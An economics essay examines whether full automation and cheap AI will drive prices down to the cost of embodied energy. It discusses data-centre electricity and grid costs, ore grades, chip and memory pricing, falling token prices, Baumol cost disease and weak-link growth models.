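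Data centres have increased demand for both electricity and grid capacity. American electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then grew by 2.1 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025, according to Koomey, in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. The IEA estimates that data centres accounted for about half of the 2025 growth, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. US consumers paid 5.9 percent more for electricity in May 2026 than a year before, while prices in general rose 4.2 percent. Yang and An (2026), in *人工智能技术红利未至，通胀冲击先行*, a commentary in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, attribute the difference to data centres competing with other users for limited grid capacity. The oil shock and spending on ageing local networks also raised power prices over these years, so the gap of 1.7 points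 is probably an upper limit on how much data centres raised the national average.

The effect of data centres is much easier to see in the market run by PJM, which operates the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Besides buying electricity, PJM pays power stations to promise to be available when demand peaks. An auction sets the payment, which was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2024, $269.92 for the next year, and $329.17 for the year after that, the maximum the rules allowed. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including ones that developers had only forecast, accounted for $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 bill, or 63 percent of it. Nearly all the money went to existing power stations, which received nine times as much as the year before for the same promise. Utilities passed this scarcity rent on to households.

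Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared US states between 2019 and 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to rise less where electricity use grew more. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, and extra sales spread it over more units. A new data centre can therefore lower its neighbours' bills if the grid has spare capacity, but will raise them if it doesn't. Grids without spare capacity are becoming common. Yang and An write that grid connections have delayed 30 to 50 percent of planned data-centre projects to 2028.

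### When machines bid for power

The robot in the previous section embodied 1.25 kWh in each hour of its work. Suppose the least valuable job robots still do, perhaps raking leaves, is worth $1 an hour to the customer, and nobody can produce any more electricity. Robot owners will then bid the price of electricity up to 80 cents per kWh, because 1.25 kWh costs $1 at that price. A solar farm that produces power for 4 cents per kWh then earns its owner 76 cents of rent per kWh. Nobody can profit by undercutting this price, since the farm has no more electricity to sell.

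If energy is expensive, everything can cost exactly the energy embodied in it, as Altman and Musk predict, and nothing will be cheap. Low prices therefore also depend on people adding power stations as fast as machines multiply. If they can, competition will hold the price of electricity near 4 cents per kilowatt-hour or lower. The AI build-out offers a small test, and so far developers have ordered data centres faster than utilities could connect them.

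Over a longer period, the answer depends on how much land is available. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. A solar farm yields roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so meeting all of this demand with solar power would take about 2 million square kilometres, an area the size of Mexico. Deserts could provide this, and a good site would earn little rent. At ten times present energy use, the farms would need 13 percent of the world's land, and their owners would have to outbid farmers and towns for much of it.

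### Poor ores

Most of the cost of mining copper comes from moving and crushing rock. A century ago American mines worked ore with more than 2 percent copper, and a typical mine now works ore with about 0.6 percent. Suppose that digging, hauling and grinding a tonne of rock takes 40 kWh and that the mill recovers 90 percent of the metal. At 0.6 percent, producing a tonne of copper takes 185 tonnes of rock and 7,400 kWh, which costs $400 at the 2024 average price of energy. At 0.1 percent, it takes about 1,100 tonnes of rock and $2,400 of energy. Copper sold for more than $10,000 a tonne at the start of 2026, so the cost of energy alone would not make the poorer ore unprofitable. It is unprofitable today mainly because of the cost of trucks, mills and crews to handle six times as much rock, and full automation would cut that cost sharply.

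H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg argued in *The Age of Substitutability* (1976) that with enough cheap energy, people could live almost indefinitely on the common elements of the Earth's crust, such as iron, aluminium and silicon, using them in place of scarcer ones. Phosphorus was one of their few exceptions, because nothing can replace it in fertiliser. Aluminium already fits their argument, since it makes up about 8 percent of the crust and electricity is among the largest costs of turning its ore into metal.

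The geologist Brian Skinner pointed out a limit in the same year. In copper ore, the metal sits in separate grains of sulphide, which a mill can float away from the crushed rock. Below a concentration of roughly 0.1 percent, most copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary minerals, and a refiner would have to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out. Skinner estimated that the energy needed rises at least tenfold at this point. Very cheap energy could still make this affordable, but the price of copper would then be many times the energy cost of mining it today.

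Cheap energy does little to speed up the supply of raw materials. S&P Global found that recent mines took more than 15 years on average to go from discovery to production, much of it spent on surveys, financing and permits. *Energy limitations on materials availability* points out that the output of minor metals such as tellurium, used in some solar panels, cannot rise quickly because they are by-products of copper or zinc mining. Recycling helps only partly, since fertiliser and cement cannot be recycled. Refining is another bottleneck. China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that IEA (2025) classes as strategic for energy, and it can charge more than its costs or withhold supply for political reasons.

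Copper is an example of how these delays turn into rent. Yang and An report that a data centre takes 27 to 33 tonnes of copper per megawatt, and cite forecasts that American data-centre load will grow from 80 gigawatts in 2025 to 150 in 2028. At 30 tonnes per megawatt, that growth would take 2.1 million tonnes of copper over three years, or about 3 percent of what the world mines in that time. S&P Global, which also counts demand from electric cars and new power lines, expects supply to fall 10 million tonnes short of demand in 2040. In September 2025 a mudslide stopped work at Grasberg in Indonesia, one of the world's largest copper mines, and the price rose to records over the following months. Data-centre developers are unlikely to use less copper if its price rises, because at $10,000 a tonne the copper for one megawatt costs about $300,000, while the building and its power equipment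 cost about $10 million before any chips are installed. The price of copper could double with little effect on a developer's total costs, and the owners of existing mines would collect the difference.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues. They chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

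Simon was right about the decade, but he was also lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980, a deep recession followed, and in 1985 a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski, in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 onwards and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. But Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, in *Luck or Insight?* (2020), found that Simon would have won most of them.

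The two studies differ mainly in what they compare metal prices with. Kiel and her colleagues adjusted for consumer prices, while Pooley and Tupy measured how long an average worker had to work to buy the metals. Wages rose faster than consumer prices over the century, so a metal whose real price stayed flat still took fewer and fewer hours of work to buy. Pooley and Tupy's measure is the better guide to how well people have lived, but full automation may leave no wages to use as a measure. Relative to the prices of other goods, metal prices have stayed roughly flat. Better machinery has about made up for poorer ore, but it has not lowered metal prices nearly as fast as those of manufactured goods.

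### Can energy shrink to almost nothing?

In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, recounts an argument he had with an economist at a dinner. Murphy argued that energy use must level off because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. If energy use keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century, the Earth's surface will reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. The economist accepted this but replied that the economy could keep growing by using energy better and by producing things that need little of it.

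Murphy thinks efficiency gains will run out soon. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), he estimates that overall efficiency can roughly double, because engines and power stations that burn fuel use two-thirds of American energy and cannot become much more than twice as efficient. According to Dork Scratchings' *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022), which summarises Murphy's later article in *Nature Physics*, lamps became about a thousand times more efficient over 500 years, but can improve only by another factor of three now that LEDs exist.

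After that, growth would have to come from things that use hardly any energy. Murphy calculated that if growth continued at 5 percent a year, such things would make up 98 percent of the economy by the end of this century, and food, energy and manufactured goods would cost next to nothing compared with incomes. He called this "bizarre", although it is close to what Altman and Musk forecast. He argued that it could not happen, partly because farmers would not accept earning far less than everyone else. He also argued that the price of energy has a floor, because if energy became that cheap, someone could buy all of it and make everyone else pay far more for it. The economist eventually conceded a floor of perhaps 1 percent of GDP. Murphy concluded that real growth would stop there, since any further growth would raise the price of energy in proportion and would only be inflation.

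The economist Noah Smith answered on his blog, Noahpinion, that air is also finite, essential and practically free, yet nobody tries to corner the market in it, because anyone who tried would drive up the price by buying and then lose money when selling. He added that a virtual world could keep getting better for its inhabitants without using more energy, even if some people refused to live in it. He also noted that economists' growth models cover decades and are not forecasts for the year 2400.

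Smith is right about cornering, and full automation also disposes of the argument about farmers, because there would be none. His comparison with air is weaker. Air costs nothing because there is more of it than anyone wants. If energy use had reached a cap and machines could still do something useful with another kWh, their owners would bid for it without any speculator's help. How much of total income they would end up paying depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between energy and everything else used in production. With a constant elasticity, the share *s* of income that goes to energy follows

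$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k\left(\frac{E}{X}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where *E* is the supply of energy, *X* the quantity of all other inputs and *k* a constant. Suppose that energy starts with 5 percent of income and its supply never changes, while robots multiply everything else by ten.

| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Energy's share of income | Price of energy in terms of other goods |
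|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 times as large | 34% | 48 times as high |
| 1 | 8.9 times as large | 5% | 8.9 times as high |
| 2 | 9.3 times as large | 1.6% | 3.1 times as high |

Energy becomes more expensive in every row because everything else has become more plentiful. Its share of income can still shrink, as Smith expects, if other things replace it easily. The middle row also shows where Murphy's reasoning goes wrong, since a rise in one relative price is not inflation. Energy's share stays at a floor of 5 percent and its price rises in step with output, yet people have almost nine times as much as before. Growth stops only when the elasticity is below one. At 0.5, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many robots people built.

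Estimates of the elasticity depend on how long people have to adjust. John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, estimated from American data that it is close to zero from one year to the next. Drivers still have to get to work when petrol doubles in price, which is why energy's share of GDP jumped between 1970 and 1981. Over decades, high prices led firms to develop engines and factories that used less energy, and these efficiency gains, which Murphy expects to run out, brought the share down again.

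Murphy's limit seems remote at 2.3 percent growth, but at the 30 percent a year that some people expect from robots building robots, it would take about 35 years for energy use to match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Heat would cause trouble well before then. If fission or fusion plants released heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, they would warm the planet more than half as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide does. That much heat is about 60 times present energy use, a level that 30 percent growth would reach in 16 years.

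## Whether computing power is getting as cheap as its electricity

Altman's narrow claim is that electricity will become nearly all of the price of an AI model's answer. Companies already sell these answers to developers by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long, and publish their prices. A falling price alone would not show that Altman is right. If an answer and the electricity used to produce it both became ten times cheaper, electricity would still be the same small part of the price.

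### How fast AI has become cheaper

The fastest estimated declines in the cost of AI come from the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the tests, the cost of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never got cheaper so fast, according to the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

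The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach that level can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline in 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only 7 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, prices per token fell by about 40 percent a year, although the data fit anything from 10 to 59 percent.

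The two rates differ because companies seldom cut the price of an old model. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, and a rival twice as capable goes on sale at the same price. An index that tracks each product's price shows no change, but a dollar now buys twice the capability. In Zhu's data, the average posted price rose slightly, and the entire decline in quality-adjusted price came from better models at similar prices.

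His adjustment depends on benchmark scores, and results on six of the ten benchmarks that anchor his scale suggested that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the measured distances between them and slowed the estimated decline to about 30 percent a year.

Much of the gap between 40 percent and 13-fold comes from which models are counted. Roodman and Bye follow a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu averages over every model on sale, including ones that few people use. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold in a year when he counted each listing equally, and 21-fold when he weighted models by the tokens customers bought. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also followed the price of a fixed level of performance, and found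 that it fell five- to tenfold a year.

The price per token can also be misleading, since a newer model may use many more tokens to finish the same job. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. His token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and he had prices for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach each score, so his result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's.

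Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch AI article, objected that part of the fall in price comes from investors subsidising AI companies. Subsidies could explain a low price at one moment, but they are a poor explanation of a 13-fold fall every year, because a company that goes from selling at cost to selling at half its cost halves its price only once.

Better chips explain a small part of the fall. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Together, these gains come to about 4.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of three may reflect thinner margins, or models that companies have tuned to do well on tests.

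### The cost of an hour of computing

Epoch AI's newest estimate is that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. An earlier version, which assumed older chips, was $10.8 billion for the same power.

| Cost of owning the data centre | $ billion a year | Per chip-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.1 | $1.07 | 60% |
| Networking | 0.7 | 15 cents | 8% |
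| Buildings, power equipment and land | 1.8 | 38 cents | 21% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 12 cents | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | 0.3 | 6 cents | 4% |
| Total | 8.5 | $1.78 | 100% |

The servers' share and the total running cost come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which also puts the upfront cost at $38 billion. The other rows follow from the model's inputs. For electricity these are a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, equipment that runs at 71 percent of full power on average, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads:

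$$1{,}000{,}000 \text{ kW} \times 8{,}760 \text{ h} \times 0.71 \times 1.14 \times \$0.0834 \approx \$590 \text{ million}$$

In the model, each dollar spent on servers and networking adds 24 cents to annual costs, and each dollar spent on buildings adds 13 cents. The chip-hour column assumes Nvidia's current racks, in which 72 chips and their supporting parts draw about 132 kilowatts.

Those yearly charges cover depreciation, which is the value that equipment loses as it ages, and the return that investors require. If servers last five or six years and buildings fifteen or twenty, the return to investors is $2 billion to $3 billion of the total, at least three times the electricity bill. The centre costs about $13 billion a year if the servers last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

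Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* found that companies typically stop training their largest models on a chip about four years after its release. Chips rarely wear out that fast, but they lose value because the next generation does more work for the same money.

Electricity is about a fourteenth of the cost of computing, and its share doesn't seem to be rising. Epoch AI finds that chips' computation per dollar and computation per watt have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as many watts as before. The cost of computing can approach the cost of its electricity only if computation per dollar grows faster than computation per watt.

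Automating the factories might bring the cost of computing power close to the cost of its electricity, since it would make chips cheaper without changing how much power they use. Electricity would make up 43 percent of the cost if everything else in the table became ten times cheaper, and 88 percent if everything else became a hundred times cheaper. Altman predicted this fall towards the cost of electricity and linked it to the automation of data-centre production.

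But if everything except electricity became free, an hour of computing would be only 14 times cheaper. The cost of reaching a given test score has been falling by almost that factor every year, mainly because each answer needs less computing. These efficiency gains have lowered the cost of AI far more than bringing the price of computing down to the cost of its electricity ever could, and they also reduce the electricity bill.

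### From electricity to the price of a query

Estimates of the energy used for an ordinary chatbot answer agree fairly well. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) compares Altman's 0.34 watt-hours with Google's figure of 0.24 for its median Gemini text prompt and Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 for GPT-4o, the model behind much of ChatGPT until mid-2025. At the time, OpenAI charged developers $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so a 500-token answer of about 375 words cost them half a cent.

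| One GPT-4o answer of 500 tokens | Cents | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 0.3 Wh at 8.34 cents per kWh | 0.0025 | 0.5% |
| All data-centre costs, at 14.4 times the electricity | 0.036 | 7% |
| Price to a developer | 0.5 | 100% |

The middle row is rough because it applies the costs of a 2026 data centre to a model that OpenAI released in 2024. It still shows that running the model accounted for only about 7 percent of the price. The rest had to cover training, research, staff, chips that stood idle at quiet hours, free ChatGPT users, and any profit. Electricity was only part of that 7 percent, so making it free would have lowered the price too little for developers to notice.

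### Profit on chips, and the memory shortage

Servers are the largest cost in computing, and much of what buyers pay for them is profit. Nvidia has sold about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, and in the results it reported in November 2026, more than half of its revenue was profit after tax.

Epoch AI calculates that the memory, processors, packaging and other components in AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $52 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to the quarterly figures Epoch AI uses to track performance per dollar, though that total also includes some Chinese chips. The parts therefore cost roughly a quarter of the price, and the rest paid for design, software, research, taxes and profit.

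If competition cut the cost of servers to a quarter of today's level, the data centre would cost about $4.7 billion a year, and electricity would still be only an eighth of that. Competition alone could not cut the cost that far, because servers also contain parts whose makers earn much thinner margins. For computing to cost no more than its electricity, wages and profit would have to disappear from every earlier stage of production too, including the factories that make the memory and the makers of the machines those factories use.

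Memory has become the most expensive of these stages. High-bandwidth memory, a fast kind stacked beside the processor, rose from 52 percent of component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In December 2025, a Micron executive described the market as "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years.

The shortage has spread to products unrelated to AI. According to an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory, which is used for AI, takes three to four times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Each gigabyte a factory makes for AI therefore means several fewer for phones and laptops. Some memory prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025.

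Epoch AI finds that in 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up prices in other industries that buy from the same memory makers, such as smartphones, cars and games consoles. As a result, according to Huxiu, the world PC market is likely to shrink by 11 percent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 percent.

Carollo and colleagues find the same pattern in American prices. Prices have risen for goods that go directly into data centres, especially memory chips, and may rise further while demand exceeds what factories can make. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features to it. These increases were large enough to raise overall inflation, while AI's effect on productivity across the economy still looks small. So far, AI has raised the prices of its inputs sooner than it has lowered the prices of what other companies make with it.

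### Why spending rises while prices fall

If a price falls by 90 percent and people buy twenty times as much, they spend twice as much as before. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each one percent change in price. When it is greater than one, a lower price leads to higher spending. William Stanley Jevons similarly argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for many more purposes.

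Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year. If each dollar also buys about 49 percent more performance each year, Anthropic is getting about six times as much computation each year as the year before, not counting any improvement in its algorithms.

Demand for AI would have grown even if prices had stayed the same, because people are also buying work that no model could do at any price two years ago, such as long software projects. The growth in demand therefore doesn't prove that price elasticity is high. Either way, a company's bill for AI can rise every year while each answer gets cheaper, and the money goes to whoever owns the scarce parts of the supply chain.

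### Is the shortage of chips temporary?

The main reason to expect the chip shortage to end is that companies can manufacture more chips when prices are high. Nothing in a chip is as hard to replace as a plot of land in a city. Huxiu reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, plans to spend $165 billion on new factories. Memory makers have lost a lot of money by building too much during past booms, and could do so again.

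Competition with Nvidia is also growing. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, one of those chips gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best. This comparison favors Google because it uses the price Google pays its manufacturers but the price Nvidia charges its customers. Still, the gap roughly indicates how much Nvidia could lose to a rival that sold chips at cost. Google and Broadcom have begun selling Google's chips to other companies.

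A new advanced chip factory takes two to four years to build, but under full automation, robots working around the clock might finish one much sooner. They would also need to build the equipment, because the output of the whole supply chain can grow only as fast as its slowest stage. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the 165-ton machines that print the finest circuits. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an economy that AI gradually automates, accounts for such limits by making it costly to expand computing capacity quickly. It also lets users add an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. The model assumes a planner who acts for everyone, so it leaves out Nvidia's markup.

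The best evidence on the other side is that computing power has remained scarce since 2022 despite rapid growth in capacity. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year, which multiplies it by more than 100 in four years. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Huxiu, electricity was the tightest constraint on building data centres in 2024 and 2025, and chips were in 2026. Altman has said that the bottleneck moves from one part of the supply chain to another. Customers have booked all of TSMC's most advanced production until 2028, and SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030.

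Chipmakers also have reason to be cautious. TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because it was unclear whether demand for AI would last, and memory makers cut back too. A supplier that has survived several gluts may prefer a long shortage to the risk of another glut. Financing may slow the growth of both supply and demand. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that investment by five of the largest buyers of computing power (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at that rate.

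Full automation would increase demand further, because computing power would then do the work of people. If an AI system running on one chip could do work worth $30 an hour, companies would bid the price of an hour on that chip close to $30, as they would for a scarce robot, although the owner's cost is $1.78 and the electricity costs 12 cents. Owners would collect the difference between price and cost as scarcity rent until manufacturers had made enough chips.

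Computing power could take a while to get as cheap as its electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once. The United States has about 170 million workers, so even the high figure is only about one copy per American worker, with none left for other countries. The same memory could run billions of copies of smaller, more efficient models. So work that last year's models can do is already cheap and should keep getting cheaper, even while the chips that run the best model cost far more than their electricity. The size of that gap will depend on how much more the best model is worth to its users than a cheap one.

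## Why a few slow tasks can keep prices up

In the robot example, one minute of human work per robot-hour raised the price of the hour from 6.25 cents to 68.75 cents. Human work would raise prices in the same way across an economy that had automated almost everything, because most products would still need a little work that machines could not do. That work would also get more expensive as everything else got cheaper, as the economist William Baumol explained in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967).

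### Two industries and one wage

Baumol divided the economy into industries where output per hour of work keeps rising and industries where it hardly changes. One of his examples of the second kind was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players a total of two and a half hours of work, and better technology does not reduce that.

Suppose an hour of work produces either one pair of shoes or one haircut, everyone earns $20 an hour, and each product sells for $20. New machines then let a shoemaker produce ten pairs an hour. If shoes still sell for $20, shoe companies can pay $200 an hour, and barbers will leave for the factories until barbershops pay $200 too. A haircut then costs $200, although barbers work no faster than before. If competition instead cuts the price of shoes to $2, wages and haircuts stay at $20. Either way, a haircut now costs as much as ten pairs of shoes.

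In symbols, a barber gives *a* haircuts an hour, and a shoemaker produces *b* pairs an hour at the start, a number that grows at the rate *g*. Both earn the wage *w*. After *t* years,

$$\frac{p_{\text{haircut}}}{p_{\text{shoes}}} = \frac{w/a}{w/(b\,e^{gt})} = \frac{b}{a}\,e^{gt}$$

The wage cancels out, so the price of a haircut, measured in shoes, rises as fast as shoemakers' productivity. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

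"Disease" is a harsh word for this effect when people's pay keeps up, because an hour of work can still buy one haircut and can now buy ten pairs of shoes instead. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* (2023) discusses what happens to poorer households when personal services become more expensive and incomes grow apart. Someone who still earns $20 an hour when barbers charge $200 has to work ten hours for a haircut.

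Suppose people always want one haircut for each pair of shoes, and half the workers cut hair. If shoemaking becomes ten times as productive, ten out of every eleven workers will cut hair, and everyone will have 82 percent more shoes and haircuts. After a thousandfold improvement, nearly all workers are barbers, people have about twice what they started with, and further progress in shoemaking adds almost nothing. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to AI and suggested that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Slow-improving services that companies buy from each other, such as bookkeeping, hold growth back less than haircuts do, because each small improvement in them also lowers costs in other industries.

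Baumol's argument still applies under full automation, even though there would be no wages. The wage matters only because it is the price of an hour that could go to either industry, and a robot-hour could also go to either. If robots became ten times faster at making shoes and no faster at cutting hair, a haircut would again cost ten pairs of shoes. But it could still be very cheap. At 1.25 kWh per robot-hour, an hour-long haircut would use about six cents' worth of electricity, and it would be expensive only compared with shoes that cost less than a cent.

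### The price of the whole basket

The broad claim is about most of what people buy, so it needs a price for the whole basket. With a constant elasticity of substitution *σ*, the cost of being as well off as before, as a fraction of what it used to cost, is

$$P = \left(\sum_i s_i\,x_i^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of spending that went to good *i* at the start, and $x_i$ is its new price as a fraction of the old one. The new share of spending on good *i* is $s_i x_i^{1-\sigma}$ divided by the sum in the brackets.

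Suppose that people spend the same amount on two goods, that *σ* is 0.5, and that one of the goods becomes 100 times cheaper. The exponent 1 − *σ* is 0.5, so we take the square root of each relative price. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. Squaring that gives 0.30, so the basket still costs 30 percent of what it did. The cheap good's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 9 percent. If the cheap good becomes completely free, the sum is 0.5, and the basket costs 25 percent of what it did.

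| Elasticity of substitution | Cost of the basket when one good is 100 times cheaper | Cheap good's share of spending | Cost of the basket when that good is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 4% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 9% | 25% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 99% | 0% |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the slow goods set a floor on the basket's price. Most of the possible gain has arrived by the time the other goods are 100 times cheaper. When the elasticity is one or more, the basket's price can fall arbitrarily close to zero, because people can keep switching to the goods that are getting cheaper.

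The floor depends heavily on the share of spending that goes to slow goods at the start, *s*, and equals $s^{1/(1-\sigma)}$. At an elasticity σ of 0.5, the floor is 25 percent of the original cost if slow goods start at half of spending. If they start at 5 percent, the floor is 0.25 percent, which would make people 400 times richer. Even a basket that costs a quarter as much is worth about 70 years of income growth at 2 percent a year. For this reason, Coey (2025) argued that the cost disease is mostly a distraction. Measured growth can stall while AI transforms large parts of the economy and raises living standards a lot.

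The calculation assumes that producers can supply more of the slow good at its old price, as they can if former shoemakers learn to cut hair. If they can't, its price rises when everyone spends on it the money they save on the other good. If its supply is fixed, the same two-good household ends up only twice as well off instead of four times.

### Weak links in production

One slow task can hold back production, much as one expensive item can keep up the cost of a shopping basket. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring had become brittle in the cold, although the rest of the shuttle worked. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal. Economists now call a task a weak link if production cannot do without it and it limits output when everything else is plentiful.

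Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) built an economic model on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, every product requires a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting the seed on a farm. For each task, a firm uses either a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. Doing one task better does little to make up for doing another badly, which the model represents with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3.

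If AI became infinitely productive at some of the tasks, and the output of all the others stayed the same, total output would rise by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where *s* is the share of costs that those tasks account for today. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives this example to general audiences. With the elasticity of 0.3 that he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is only 0.9 percent. Automating all the work that a person could do remotely on a computer, about a third of costs, would raise output by 19 percent.

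These gains are small partly because the formula keeps the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Automating tasks that make up a third of costs would free the people and equipment that used to do them. If all those people and machines moved to the remaining tasks and worked as well as those already there, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and total output would rise by 78 percent instead of 19 percent. Programmers would need time to become good electricians, so the true figure lies between the two and would rise as people retrained.

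Radiology is an example of a job with a weak link. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists than in 2016 and that their pay has risen. Radiologists do other work besides reading scans, and that work became more valuable when scans became easier to read.

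Weak links matter more when the elasticity is low, and Jones and Tonetti support their low value with the history of computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers easily replaced other inputs, their owners would be collecting a growing share of income. Instead, computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. The figures come from statistics published in 2024, so they largely predate the current rush to build data centres, but they cover decades in which computing rapidly got cheaper.

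### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to estimate how much automation has contributed to American productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital. In the model, replacing a person with a machine adds nothing at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, and that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

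To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistics record. In a step they call "heroic", they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, the share was about a third in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

The results depend heavily on the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the history no longer shows that automation mattered much. The estimates have also changed. In a February talk summarised in Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation. The 87 percent figure comes from a draft dated the end of March,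 in which they warn that the numbers may change.

### Two simulations of the future

When research is added to the same model, machines do a growing share of research as well as production, so automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the average pace of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year now to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Jones's later slides, from May 2026, show growth reaching 13 percent by 2040.

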